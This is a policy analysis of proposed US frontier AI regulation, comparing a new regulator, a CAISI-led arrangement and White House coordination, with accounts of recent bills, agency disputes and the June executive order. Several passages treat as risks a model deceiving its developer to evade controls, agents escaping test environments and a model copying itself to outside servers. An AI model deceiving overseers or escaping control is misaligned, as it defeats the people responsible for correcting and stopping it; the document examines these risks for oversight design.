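A regulator for frontier AI needs to know which models and companies it regulates. The FRONTIER Act's main criterion, the amount of computation used in training, is practical because a developer can work it out before training starts. A test of capabilities, like the hacking benchmark in the June executive order, is more closely tied to the danger but is possible only once the model exists.

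The amount of computation used to train a model is an imperfect guide to its capability, though, because engineers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. The July text requires the Under Secretary to consider these efficiency gains when reviewing the threshold, but it allows the Under Secretary only to raise the threshold, and efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. If a company trained a model as capable as today's best with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, the law would not cover that model unless Congress amended it.

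The financial thresholds leave another gap. Under the July text, a laboratory that spent billions of dollars on research but sold nothing would have to report incidents, but it would be exempt from the safety framework and the annual audit. The June draft would not have covered such a laboratory at all because it applied a revenue test to every developer. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the privacy think tank FPF, points out that state laws differ in this respect. FPF also found that the June draft's list of reportable incidents left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. The sponsors had added these by July.

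The sponsors answer that they aimed the law at the most serious risks. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes a "risk-based framework", and the heaviest duties do fall on companies that can spend $10 billion. With about five frontier laboratories, hardly anyone disputes who belongs on the list today. The boundary will get harder to draw as more companies catch up, which is a weak reason to have no regulator but does support letting the regulator raise or lower the thresholds.

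### Hiring staff and getting started

The objection about time is more serious. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July text creates the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions section. The Under Secretary then has 180 days to set minimum standards for safety frameworks, design a licensing system for verifiers and decide which changes to a model trigger new duties. Each rule needs a public comment period. The government would also have to hire the staff and find an expert to lead them within the same 180 days.

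CAISI's slow growth since the government announced its predecessor in late 2023 suggests the difficulty. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* warns that a requirement to test models before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". With too few testers, a regulator would have to delay releases or approve models it had barely examined.

Private verifiers might ease the shortage, and both FRONTIER and MONITOR depend on them. But that industry hardly exists yet, and under the July text the government must write licensing rules before it can license anyone. The commentary suggests that, with so few laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent. SAFE relies on government testing, so the government would have to recruit the evaluators itself.

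Congress may not act soon either. The current bills expire when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and sponsors must then reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Republican support matters a good deal. Among Republicans, Celeste Maloy of Utah has signed on to SAFE, but Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill.

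Even if SAFE became law in January 2027, most of it would take effect only in July 2028. In November, Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported that some people expected recursive self-improvement as early as the summer of 2027. If it came then, the regulator would get its ordinary powers about a year later.

SAFE's early halting power is the best available reply. It would let the government lawfully stop a developer during the waiting period, which it cannot do now. The Secretary would still need evidence, and until the embedded evaluators arrived, that evidence would have to come from whistleblowers, CAISI's voluntary tests or the companies themselves. Without staff, the emergency power might work after a visible disaster, when the facts were plain, but it would be much less useful for spotting a model that was quietly deceiving its overseers.

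Congress could shorten the wait by building on CAISI, as the June draft proposed, instead of starting a new agency from scratch. It could also provide money and hiring powers in the first months after the law passes and leave the full licensing or verification system for later. Even with both steps, a regulator would take time to set up. That time starts only when a law passes, so anyone who expects to need a regulator in 2029 has a reason to want the law in 2027.

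### Overlap with other agencies

A single frontier AI regulator would share authority over AI companies with existing agencies. The FTC would still pursue deceptive claims, and health regulators would still review medical software. Companies fear having to meet different requirements from several agencies, and supporters of the existing agencies fear that the new regulator would sideline those agencies.

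The obvious division is between the model and its uses. The new body would oversee how a developer trains, tests and contains a model, while a health or banking regulator would handle what happens when a hospital or bank adopts it. This works for most cases, but the division is less clear when a fault in the model itself causes harm in one industry, because both agencies would then have good grounds to act.

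The July FRONTIER text reserves orders over imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. The clause would prevent two departments from issuing conflicting orders, but it could also create new disputes. If the Commerce Department's export control office again barred foreign nationals from using a dangerous model, the developer could argue in court that the real motive was catastrophic risk and that the government had used the wrong law. Congress would also need to time the clause carefully, because if it took effect before the new office had staff, it would limit other agencies' options while the regulator was still learning its job.

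The overlap with the states has grown since the summer. The July text would have barred new state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier AI. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's Best* presents this narrower bar as a response to critics of the June draft, which would have overridden more state law. None of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write that a report for California's governor has called for state powers to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. A developer could therefore face both a federal and a California regulator with the power to shut down its models.

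The SAFE sponsors regard this as a strength, and Jacobs calls their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". But it means the regulator would be single only within the federal government. The accountability argument still holds, because Congress would know which federal official to question, but companies would not be guaranteed a single set of rules.

### Reaching defence and intelligence agencies

The regulator would need cooperation from the NSA, the military and the Director of National Intelligence, but the Secretary of Commerce cannot give them orders. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the intelligence agencies would probably learn of it first, and they might not tell a civilian bureau whose staff lacked the necessary clearances.

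Military use is another gap. The July FRONTIER text excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a model that failed while the armed forces were using it lawfully could fall outside the regulator's powers. Under the "kill switch" clause in Trump's June memorandum, a developer that Commerce ordered to suspend a model might also have to leave the Pentagon's copy running.

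Supporters can reply that the regulator would oversee developers, so it could make OpenAI or Google stop a training run without having authority over the NSA. Commerce has also long shared decisions with security agencies. It issues many export licences after giving the Defense, State and Energy departments a chance to review them. Congress could write similar duties into an AI law, for instance by requiring the intelligence agencies to tell the regulator about threats to frontier models and the NSA to lend it testers.

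The regulator would be open to White House pressure because it would sit in Commerce, a worry that PBS News has already reported about CAISI, and putting so much in one office would make that office's mistakes more harmful. But the supporters' reply is good for a model running on its developer's own computers, because an order to the company reaches everything that matters. The reply is much weaker once a model has copied itself to machines the developer does not control, because the model would keep running even if the company obeyed the regulator in full. Stopping it would fall to network operators, the FBI and perhaps the military or foreign governments, and the head of a Commerce bureau could only ask for their help.

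## The case for a lead agency with support from other agencies

Stopping an escaped model would take many agencies, whatever Congress does. Supporters of a lead agency would therefore leave each agency's powers where they are and name one body to organise the work. CISA already has that role for parts of cybersecurity, and the Health Department has it for parts of biosecurity. On frontier AI, the lead agency would test models and keep a shared record of what they can do and how they have failed. When something went wrong, it would call in the agency with the right powers.

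Supporters of a lead agency want to keep powers in the agencies with the relevant expertise, such as the Energy Department for nuclear weapons. Since April 2024 the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on AI safety talks with China. The NNSA and Anthropic also built filters for dangerous nuclear questions, and other developers are learning the method. A new regulator would have to hire nuclear specialists away from the department or borrow them, and a lead agency could borrow them too.

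In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, the law professors Freeman and Rossi (2012) argue more broadly against merging agencies, because a merger often turns a dispute between agencies into a dispute inside one. Congress combined more than forty agencies into the Department of Homeland Security after the September 11 attacks, yet quarrels over who investigates drug trafficking continued. Overlap can also be useful, because a second agency may catch what the first one missed. But Freeman and Rossi accept that scattered authority makes system-wide risks worse when no agency is responsible for the whole. Authority over frontier AI is scattered in this way today.

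The evidence on mergers is only a weak argument against the three bills before Congress, because none of them would merge the NSA or the nuclear laboratories into another agency. A lead agency's clearer advantage is speed, since the president can name one without waiting for Congress and its staff can start with the powers and testing agreements they already have. But the next president can take the role away just as quickly.

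### How one agency can bind another

Freeman and Rossi sort the tools for coordinating agencies into duties to consult, written agreements, joint rules and direction by the president. A duty to consult is useful when one agency has the power to decide and another has relevant knowledge. Congress can make the duty weak or strong.

| Duty | What the deciding agency must do | Example | What binds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
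| May consult | Nothing, though it is free to ask | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registering a pesticide | Nothing |
| Must consult | Ask before it acts | Any federal agency whose project might harm an endangered species | The duty to ask; ignoring the answer is legally risky |
| Must answer in public | Publish the advice and its own reply | The EPA writing pesticide rules, after advice from Agriculture and Health | The duty to give reasons, which courts can review |
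| Must follow by default | Accept the advice unless it conflicts with the law, and publish findings if it refuses | The federal energy regulator licensing a hydroelectric dam | The outcome, with a narrow exception |
| Must obtain agreement | Get the other agency's consent | The Interior Department making rules on coal-mining waste | The outcome; the other agency has a veto |

CAISI would be the adviser in these arrangements. Suppose it told the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys software for much of the government, that a model hid its actions from the people supervising it. Today GSA could ignore the warning without explaining why. A duty to respond would require GSA to explain its decision publicly, and a default rule would normally require it to reject the model.

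Congress can also let one agency set a standard that another must follow. For example, the EPA sets limits on radiation from nuclear waste sites, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licences for those sites must be consistent with them. Similarly, CAISI could set a standard for keeping models under control, and agencies that buy frontier models or license their export would have to apply it. The standard would bind those agencies directly, but would affect developers only when they wanted a contract or an export licence.

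Shah (2018) warns in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that when Congress writes coordination into law, it can make it unclear who in the executive branch is accountable and make agencies harder for the president to supervise. Some supporters of a lead agency for AI might welcome looser presidential supervision, but unclear accountability would weaken their case, because they want Congress to know whom to question.

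Agencies more often rely on a memorandum of understanding, a short written agreement that divides up work or sets rules for sharing information. Courts generally will not enforce these agreements, even though they look like contracts, and an unhappy agency can defeat one by refusing to cooperate.

Congress tried a lead agency of this kind for power lines. In 2005, frustrated by long delays, it told the Energy Department to coordinate federal permits for large transmission projects. The next year, Energy and eight other agencies signed an agreement that put Energy in the lead. The agreement had little effect, and companies kept applying to one agency after another. In 2009 the nine agencies negotiated a second agreement, with deadlines and a single shared record. For projects on federal land, it replaced Energy as the lead with the Interior and Agriculture departments, which manage most of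 that land.

Like the Energy Department under the first of these agreements, CAISI can ask other agencies to work together, but those agencies make the decisions. In 2009, the negotiators gave the lead to agencies that already had authority over the land. The same approach would work for frontier AI only if some agency already had authority over the risk.

Joint rules do bind companies. In 2010 the EPA and the highway safety agency issued a joint rule on cars' fuel economy and greenhouse gas emissions, although they worked under different statutes. Only one statute let carmakers pay fines instead of meeting the standard, so the agencies created a separate path for small manufacturers. Staff often met daily. Only another rulemaking or an act of Congress could change the rule, which made it much more durable than a memorandum. Joint rules are uncommon, though. They made up 3.9% of federal rules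 in 2010, and each agency needs its own legal authority to make one. CAISI could advise on a joint rule about frontier models, but it could not help issue one because it has no rule-making power.

The president can also order executive agencies to cooperate and set deadlines. In practice, agency heads must comply because the president can dismiss them, but such orders do not bind companies. ACUS, the federal body that recommends improvements in how agencies work, drew on Freeman and Rossi's study when it proposed wider use of joint rules, agreements and consultation. Freeman and Rossi think agreements work best when the agencies see a shared benefit and have little to disagree about. When conflict is high, somebody above the agencies has to settle it. Agencies were openly fighting over frontier AI in 2026, so a lead agency would probably need that help.

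### CAISI's record as a lead

CAISI already does some of a lead agency's work. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024, with members from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. Ten national laboratories also joined, including Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024).

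The task force continued after the change of president. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025, and NIST's updated notice, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, describes TRAINS as still expanding in May 2026. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI as the chair and called it a "central hub for model testing and evaluation" within the government. These documents show who belonged to the group in spring 2026, but not how often it met or whether it has met since.

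CAISI also works with many organisations outside government. The NIST presentation lists a consortium of more than 290 organisations and agreements that give CAISI access to private tests from groups such as METR, RAND and SecureBio. The testing agreements it signed with developers in May also cover classified environments, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). In October, Scale released DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first product of Scale's partnership with CAISI.

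The centre has little funding and unstable leadership. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 budget year, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its annual funding at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had been a researcher at Anthropic. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

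In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented the new executive order, and in November ABC News reported that CAISI had still not resumed publishing them. CAISI can brief other agencies in private, but a company, state government or member of Congress without access to those briefings no longer gets the shared assessment that a lead agency is supposed to provide.

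Its place in Commerce is also uncertain. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that by October the White House planned to bring three senior CAISI officials under its own staff, and that an official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. A statute could give the centre a steadier budget and a clearer job, but it could not ensure that the director is committed.

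### Proposals for a stronger centre

In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte to write the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Even the higher figure would only have set a ceiling, because Congress would still have had to provide the money in a later budget.

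OpenAI proposed a much larger role for CAISI in a blueprint published in early June. The blueprint would require developers to let the centre evaluate models for severe risks before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. CAISI would also develop ways to measure recursive self-improvement. The blueprint calls for a government-wide plan covering computing power, biological defence and cybersecurity. It would also have Congress use recent state laws as a template for national rules, which would then override the states.

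OpenAI's plan is close to a pure lead-agency model. Testing by CAISI would become mandatory rather than voluntary, but no one could stop developers from deploying a model. OpenAI has an obvious interest in an evaluator that cannot block its models. Eight days later, its rival Anthropic published a plan modelled on aviation safety, which would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests.

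Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology examined OpenAI's blueprint line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Her main objection is that the blueprint relies on measuring loss of control and recursive self-improvement, which nobody has an agreed method for doing. It would have CAISI develop one together with the companies it is measuring. The blueprint also never defines "severe risk", although several of its duties depend on the phrase. If Congress overrode state laws before the methods were ready, it would replace a working California statute with a federal test that did not yet exist.

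Khan also questions whether other agencies can easily help. The government has classified intelligence, secure computers and weapons experts, but she writes that it lacks usable arrangements for the clearances and data sharing needed to involve them in model testing. The NNSA's work with Anthropic shows that one agency and one company can make such arrangements. A lead agency would have to make them routine across several agencies and about five developers, probably with only weeks before each release.

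Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework would give most of the technical work to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and add enforcement. NIST would write binding standards with other agencies, and an independent auditor would have to confirm that a model met them before it was released. The Senate Commerce Committee lists loss of human control and agents that escape secure test environments among the risks. Earlier in the year, Cantwell co-sponsored a bill under which CAISI would write only voluntary testing standards.

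A committee aide said that testing for biological or nuclear weapons risks might need national security experts, while outside testers might be better at finding out whether agents deceive their operators or escape. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) also reports that the framework has no legislative text and leaves enforcement, which could include civil or criminal penalties, to later negotiation. NIST has little experience of punishing companies, and it would become a regulator if Congress gave it that job. Any other agency given the job would have to rely on NIST's standards and the auditor's findings.

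Some of this has Republican support. A week later, Cantwell and Republican Senator Mike Rounds wrote to the administration asking for federal safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). They also asked for more rigorous tests of whether models can escape their test environments.

The libertarian Cato Institute conditionally welcomed Cantwell's framework. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if one statute overrides the states' laws, because he argues that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. This argument has little to do with which federal agency leads, since fifty sets of state rules would trouble companies just as much under a single regulator. It is also in tension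 with Khan's warning about timing. Congress could satisfy both critics by ending state rules only once NIST's standards were in force, though companies would then have to deal with differing state rules for longer.

### A civilian or a classified home

The administration spent much of the spring arguing over who should host the testing. The Commerce Department wanted to keep it in a civilian agency, while the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that people involved called the dispute a "knife fight". Days after CAISI announced its May agreements, NIST took the announcement down, and nobody told CAISI's staff why.

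The national security officials could cite a recent example, Anthropic's Mythos, which had found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Evaluators who test such a model need to know which attacks would matter most, and that information may reveal what American spies can do or what they know about an enemy. Publishing a test could also show attackers where to look.

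Commerce replied that companies would stop volunteering their models if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon. Companies had some reason for caution, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models. By contrast, the Federation of American Scientists' *Securing American AI Leadership*, submitted to the White House in early 2025, noted that the AI Safety Institute had broad industry support.

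Events since then are only partial evidence against Commerce's claim. Developers accepted the framework under the June order despite the NSA's role in it, but they may have done so more because of the export controls on Fable 5 than out of trust. A test of the claim would need to look at whether companies still showed the government their early and embarrassing failures, which are much easier to hide than a finished product.

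A civilian lead agency could also keep its ordinary work open and send the secret parts to cleared staff elsewhere, so the choice is less stark than the two sides suggested. CAISI's May agreements already allow it to test in classified environments, and the nuclear laboratories have tested for years without belonging to an intelligence agency.

Commerce has the better case for leading on loss of control. Evaluators learn how a model behaves when it acts on its own through long access to the model, the developer's logs and the researchers who built it, and little of that depends on classified information. The intelligence agencies would still matter if a foreign state had stolen a model or was about to lose control of one of its own models.

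### Testers who cannot give orders

The Asia Society briefing calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap". The officials who know most about testing frontier models often have no power over their release, and those with more power often cannot judge a model's behaviour. CAISI has the government's largest group of frontier testers. The NSA has far more influence in Washington but less practice judging how a model will act once deployed.

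A lead agency without binding powers can partly make up for that lack when another agency has a suitable law. CAISI's findings could support an export restriction, for example, or an FTC case over a false safety claim. Congress could require each agency to act on them within, say, 30 days or publish its reasons for refusing. Giving CAISI a legal right to examine models, as in OpenAI's blueprint, would make its findings more reliable. Both changes would be smaller than creating a new licensing system.

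Loss of control, the most serious risk, is harder for a lead agency to address because no existing law gives any agency the power to act on it. A duty to consult helps only those who already have a decision to make, and a memorandum cannot create the power to make one. The case for a lead agency depends on the needed powers already existing somewhere in the government, so for loss of control, naming a lead would improve the government's information without giving it a way to act.

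Congress could supply the missing power without giving it to CAISI, which does the testing. It might, for instance, let the Secretary of Homeland Security suspend a model that had escaped its developer's control, and require the Secretary to follow CAISI's findings or publish reasons for not doing so. This would copy the arrangement for hydroelectric dams and keep the technical judgement in the Commerce Department. In an emergency the Secretary would need to act first and consult afterwards, since even a brief consultation could take longer than the escape. If CAISI then advised that the suspension was a mistake and the Secretary refused to lift it, CAISI could only take the dispute to the White House.

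## The case for coordination from the White House

Supporters of White House coordination would first point out that when two departments disagree about a dangerous model, neither can overrule the other, and the dispute goes to the White House. The president is the only boss shared by the heads of the Defense, Justice and Commerce departments and the Director of National Intelligence. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in California and copied itself to servers abroad, the government might need the FBI, a military cyber unit, diplomats and an export control order on the same day. The head of a regulator or a lead agency would have to ask for most of that help, while White House staff could demand it in the president's name.

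They could also begin at once. President Biden's 2023 order made developers share safety test results with the government, and it didn't have to wait for Congress because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president some control over industry. But Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, notes that President Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office, so a new president can also undo such a policy quickly.

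Supporters add that agencies already have most of the powers the government needs. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. Both happened without new legislation from Congress. Bank regulators, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and prosecutors can also act when an AI system harms a bank, a patient or the victim of a crime. The supporters' claim is much weaker for a model's escape than for the damage it does afterwards, because no agency has a power that takes effect when a developer loses control of a model.

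### Those who want no new regulator

Some people favour the existing agencies because they think any gatekeeper for AI will abuse its position. Loesel, of the free-market James Madison Institute, points to China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for generative AI in 2023. Officials then started withholding approval until they found a model's answers politically acceptable. Loesel fears that an American president who asks for safeguards against cyberweapons could eventually ask why a model's answers contradict federal policy. He would have developers show new capabilities to CAISI a few weeks before release and let officials respond through existing channels.

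Loesel, though, was attacking a White House plan, not a bill in Congress. It called for an interagency review in which the NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director would see models first. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute is just as wary of the president's staff. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes him on the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" in the June order. Two weeks later, in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight* (2026), Thierer said the administration's first priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic", and worried about what would happen to companies out of political favour.

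These critics therefore support only a limited form of White House coordination, in which staff keep the agencies informed and stop them from getting in each other's way but have no say over releases. This would interfere least with companies, but it would depend on developers choosing to report that they had lost control of something. The critics' fear of political pressure is also partly an argument for a statute, because the July FRONTIER text would let a developer contest an emergency order at a hearing, a protection it doesn't have when a White House official calls.

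### OSTP, the NSC and the czar

A president who wants to coordinate AI policy can run it through the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) or the security staff. Congress created OSTP in 1976 to give the president scientific analysis and judgement. Michael Kratsios needed Senate confirmation to become its director, but not for his second post as an assistant to the president, in which he gives confidential advice. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts the office's budget at about $8 million and its staff at 33 full-time positions.

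In October 2022 OSTP listed 136 staff, but its own budget paid for an estimated 42 full-time positions. Blevins and Roan (2023), in *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, explain that the office fills the gap with employees on loan from other agencies, experts from universities and non-profits, and fellows who are often paid by outside organisations. This gives a small office wide access to scientific expertise. Under Biden, the arrangement also raised questions about conflicts of interest after Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had helped fund a non-profit that paid some OSTP staff. Schmidt's organisation denied any undue influence.

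The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) coordinates agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body that President Clinton set up in 1993. OSTP manages the council, and under Biden, OSTP officials co-chaired each of its committees with an agency. For frontier AI, the council could bring NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the Health Department together with people who can read a technical evaluation. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* reports a common complaint that the council has too little authority over the agencies. The problem is worse with the security agencies, which have their own experts, secrets and much larger budgets. The June order, for example, leaves the NSA director free to ignore the science adviser's view of which models to cover.

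The NSC has far more influence over those agencies. Harvard's Belfer Center calls its process "consultative and vertical", meaning that options go up to the president and decisions come back down. Suppose the NSA wants a company to delay a model and Commerce objects. Officials from both would first meet in a policy coordination committee. If they could not agree, the dispute would go to the Deputies Committee, which consists of the agencies' seconds-in-command, and then to the Principals Committee, where the national security adviser chairs a meeting of cabinet members. The president would need to step in only if all three committees failed to settle it. Officials can bring classified intelligence to these meetings, and each department knows that a decision from the top will bind it.

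The weak point of White House coordination is that senior officials have little time for it. Cabinet members also have wars and hostages to deal with, and they tend to postpone dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. A subject that isn't urgent can lose its staff altogether, as happened when the NSC closed its health security directorate in 2018. An early sign of a model deceiving its overseers is the kind of problem they would postpone until it became an emergency, when the NSC would be the best place to handle it.

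Presidents who want one issue to get constant attention often appoint a "czar", an informal title for an adviser who promotes that issue across the government. A czar has no legal power over agencies or companies, and gets results because officials believe the president listens to the czar. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026. In May, after leaving the job, he still had enough influence to help stop an executive order that three of the most powerful officials in the administration had supported.

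Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, has done some of the coordinating since. According to Bloomberg, she usually joins a policy debate only when it poses a political risk to the president and needs a lot of coordination between agencies. A technical warning from CAISI might meet neither condition, so she might not get involved.

### The 1986 framework for biotechnology

The White House has coordinated the regulation of a new technology before, with some success. In the early 1980s, companies wanted to release genetically engineered microbes and plants outdoors, and members of Congress were asking whether the country needed a new law. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led a group of agencies that proposed a regulatory framework in 1984. OSTP published the final version, the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, in June 1986.

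The framework's central judgement was that existing statutes were mostly good enough. Agencies would assess what a product was and how people would use it, rather than treat genetic engineering as a hazard in itself. The FDA regulated food and drugs, the Agriculture Department regulated plants and plant pests, and the EPA regulated pesticides and some microbes. When more than one agency regulated a product, the framework called for a lead agency and a joint or coordinated review. For example, a maize plant that makes its own insecticide could need a field-trial permit from the Agriculture Department, EPA approval of the insecticide and an FDA food safety review.

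This gave companies a known place to apply within two years, without a fight in Congress. Engineered varieties later came to fill most of the country's maize and soybean fields. Presidents of both parties kept the framework even though no statute protected it, and OSTP updated it in 1992 and 2017. That record is the best argument against the claim that anything run from the White House disappears at the next election.

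The framework survived largely because the agencies turned it into their own rules and permits, under laws Congress had already passed. OSTP could go back to giving advice, and the EPA would have kept registering pesticides even if a new president had ignored the framework.

Those laws also caused the gaps. The Department of Agriculture regulated engineered plants under its power to keep out plant pests, which made sense when developers routinely used a bacterium that infects plants to insert genes. Developers later learned to do without it. In 2011 the department decided that those rules gave it no power over a herbicide-resistant bluegrass, because the company had made it with a gene gun and no pest DNA, although the grass was no less likely to spread as a result.

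Other failures occurred where one agency's job ended and another's began. The EPA approved StarLink, a maize that produces its own insecticide, for animal feed but not for human food, because its insecticidal protein might cause allergies. In 2000 it was found in taco shells. In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, counted six known unauthorised releases of engineered crops. It also found that the three agencies had no coordinated programme for monitoring the effects of these crops after they reached the market. In *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017), the National Academies warned that the number and variety of new products could overwhelm the agencies, and that some might fall outside every agency's jurisdiction.

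A framework like this could work well for the uses of AI. Medical regulators and bank supervisors have strong statutes, and OSTP could decide which agency acts first. The framework would do much less about loss of control. In 1986 the EPA could already refuse to register a pesticide, and the Department of Agriculture could refuse a permit for a field trial. No agency has similar power over a frontier model running inside its developer's laboratory, which is AI's closest equivalent to a field trial.

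### The order that Trump pulled

The White House handled its main AI decision of 2026 very differently. Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who wanted a formal process for the government to see such models early. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, publicly compared the idea to the FDA. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, reports that Wiles played down those remarks and officials rewrote the draft to forbid mandatory licensing. Sacks still feared that voluntary reviews would one day become compulsory.

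*Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House began briefing industry officials on Trump's AI order on the night of Tuesday, May 19. On Wednesday it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. The White House called off the ceremony on Thursday, about three hours before the start, when some company executives were already in the air.

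Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump publicly explained his decision by saying the order might weaken America's lead in AI. Politico also heard that he was unhappy because the top chief executives were not coming. These explanations are compatible, and none involves an agency finding that the order was unsafe, unlawful or unworkable.

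Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, thought the cancelled order was about as mild as a serious government response could be. They judged a voluntary review worthwhile despite its drawbacks. A company that took part might release its model later than a rival that did not, officials could play favourites when choosing which outside partners got early access, and CAISI might not have had the staff for the work (one critic had pointed to a three-month period in which companies released six models).

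Their larger complaint was that the administration had no reliable way to settle disagreements about frontier AI. They argued that dropping the order did not keep the government out of the industry, because officials would still get access to models through back channels, on terms set case by case. They expected that when an AI-driven cyberattack came, the White House would improvise under pressure and probably overreach. They concluded that stability would have to come from Congress as long as a phone call could change the president's policy.

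The order came back twelve days later. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes officials working through the weekend before a meeting on Monday, June 1, which Wiles and Bessent attended and Sacks joined by phone. Trump agreed that night, aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning, and he signed the order that day without a ceremony. Bessent had been waiting for a domestic policy before exploring a similar arrangement with China. This is a fair example of what supporters of White House coordination want, since no Commerce bureau could have tied a testing programme to a negotiation with Beijing.

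### What changed between May and June

Press and law-firm accounts differ on what the order gave Commerce and its testing centre. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the whole leaked draft, and comparing it with the signed text on the White House website resolves most of the differences.

| | Leaked May draft | Signed June order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who builds the hacking benchmark and the framework | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The same |
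| Who decides that a model is covered | The NSA director | The same |
| Commerce's part | The officials consult the director of NIST | The officials consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST |
| CAISI's part | Not named | Not named |
| Government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 90 days, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees |
| Mandatory licensing | Disclaimed | Disclaimed |

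Several accounts overstated the civilian side's role. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* lists NIST among the bodies that must build the framework, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) lists it among those that must develop the benchmark. In both versions of the order, the three lead officials only have to consult NIST. Görgen wrote that the draft left the civilian agency to decide which models were covered while the NSA tested them, but the draft gave the decision on coverage to the NSA director. Before the signing, The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* predicted that the National Cyber Director would write the framework, but he too only has to be consulted. WIRED wrongly reported that the draft would have required companies to provide access.

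Frazier and Rozenshtein reasonably expected the order to extend CAISI's testing agreements with developers, but neither version mentions CAISI or the agreements. The order therefore gave the government's most experienced frontier testers no role in a process that other agencies ran. The lobbying firm BGR noticed the one change that did concern Commerce, which added its secretary above the director of NIST and gave the secretary a formal voice but no decision to make.

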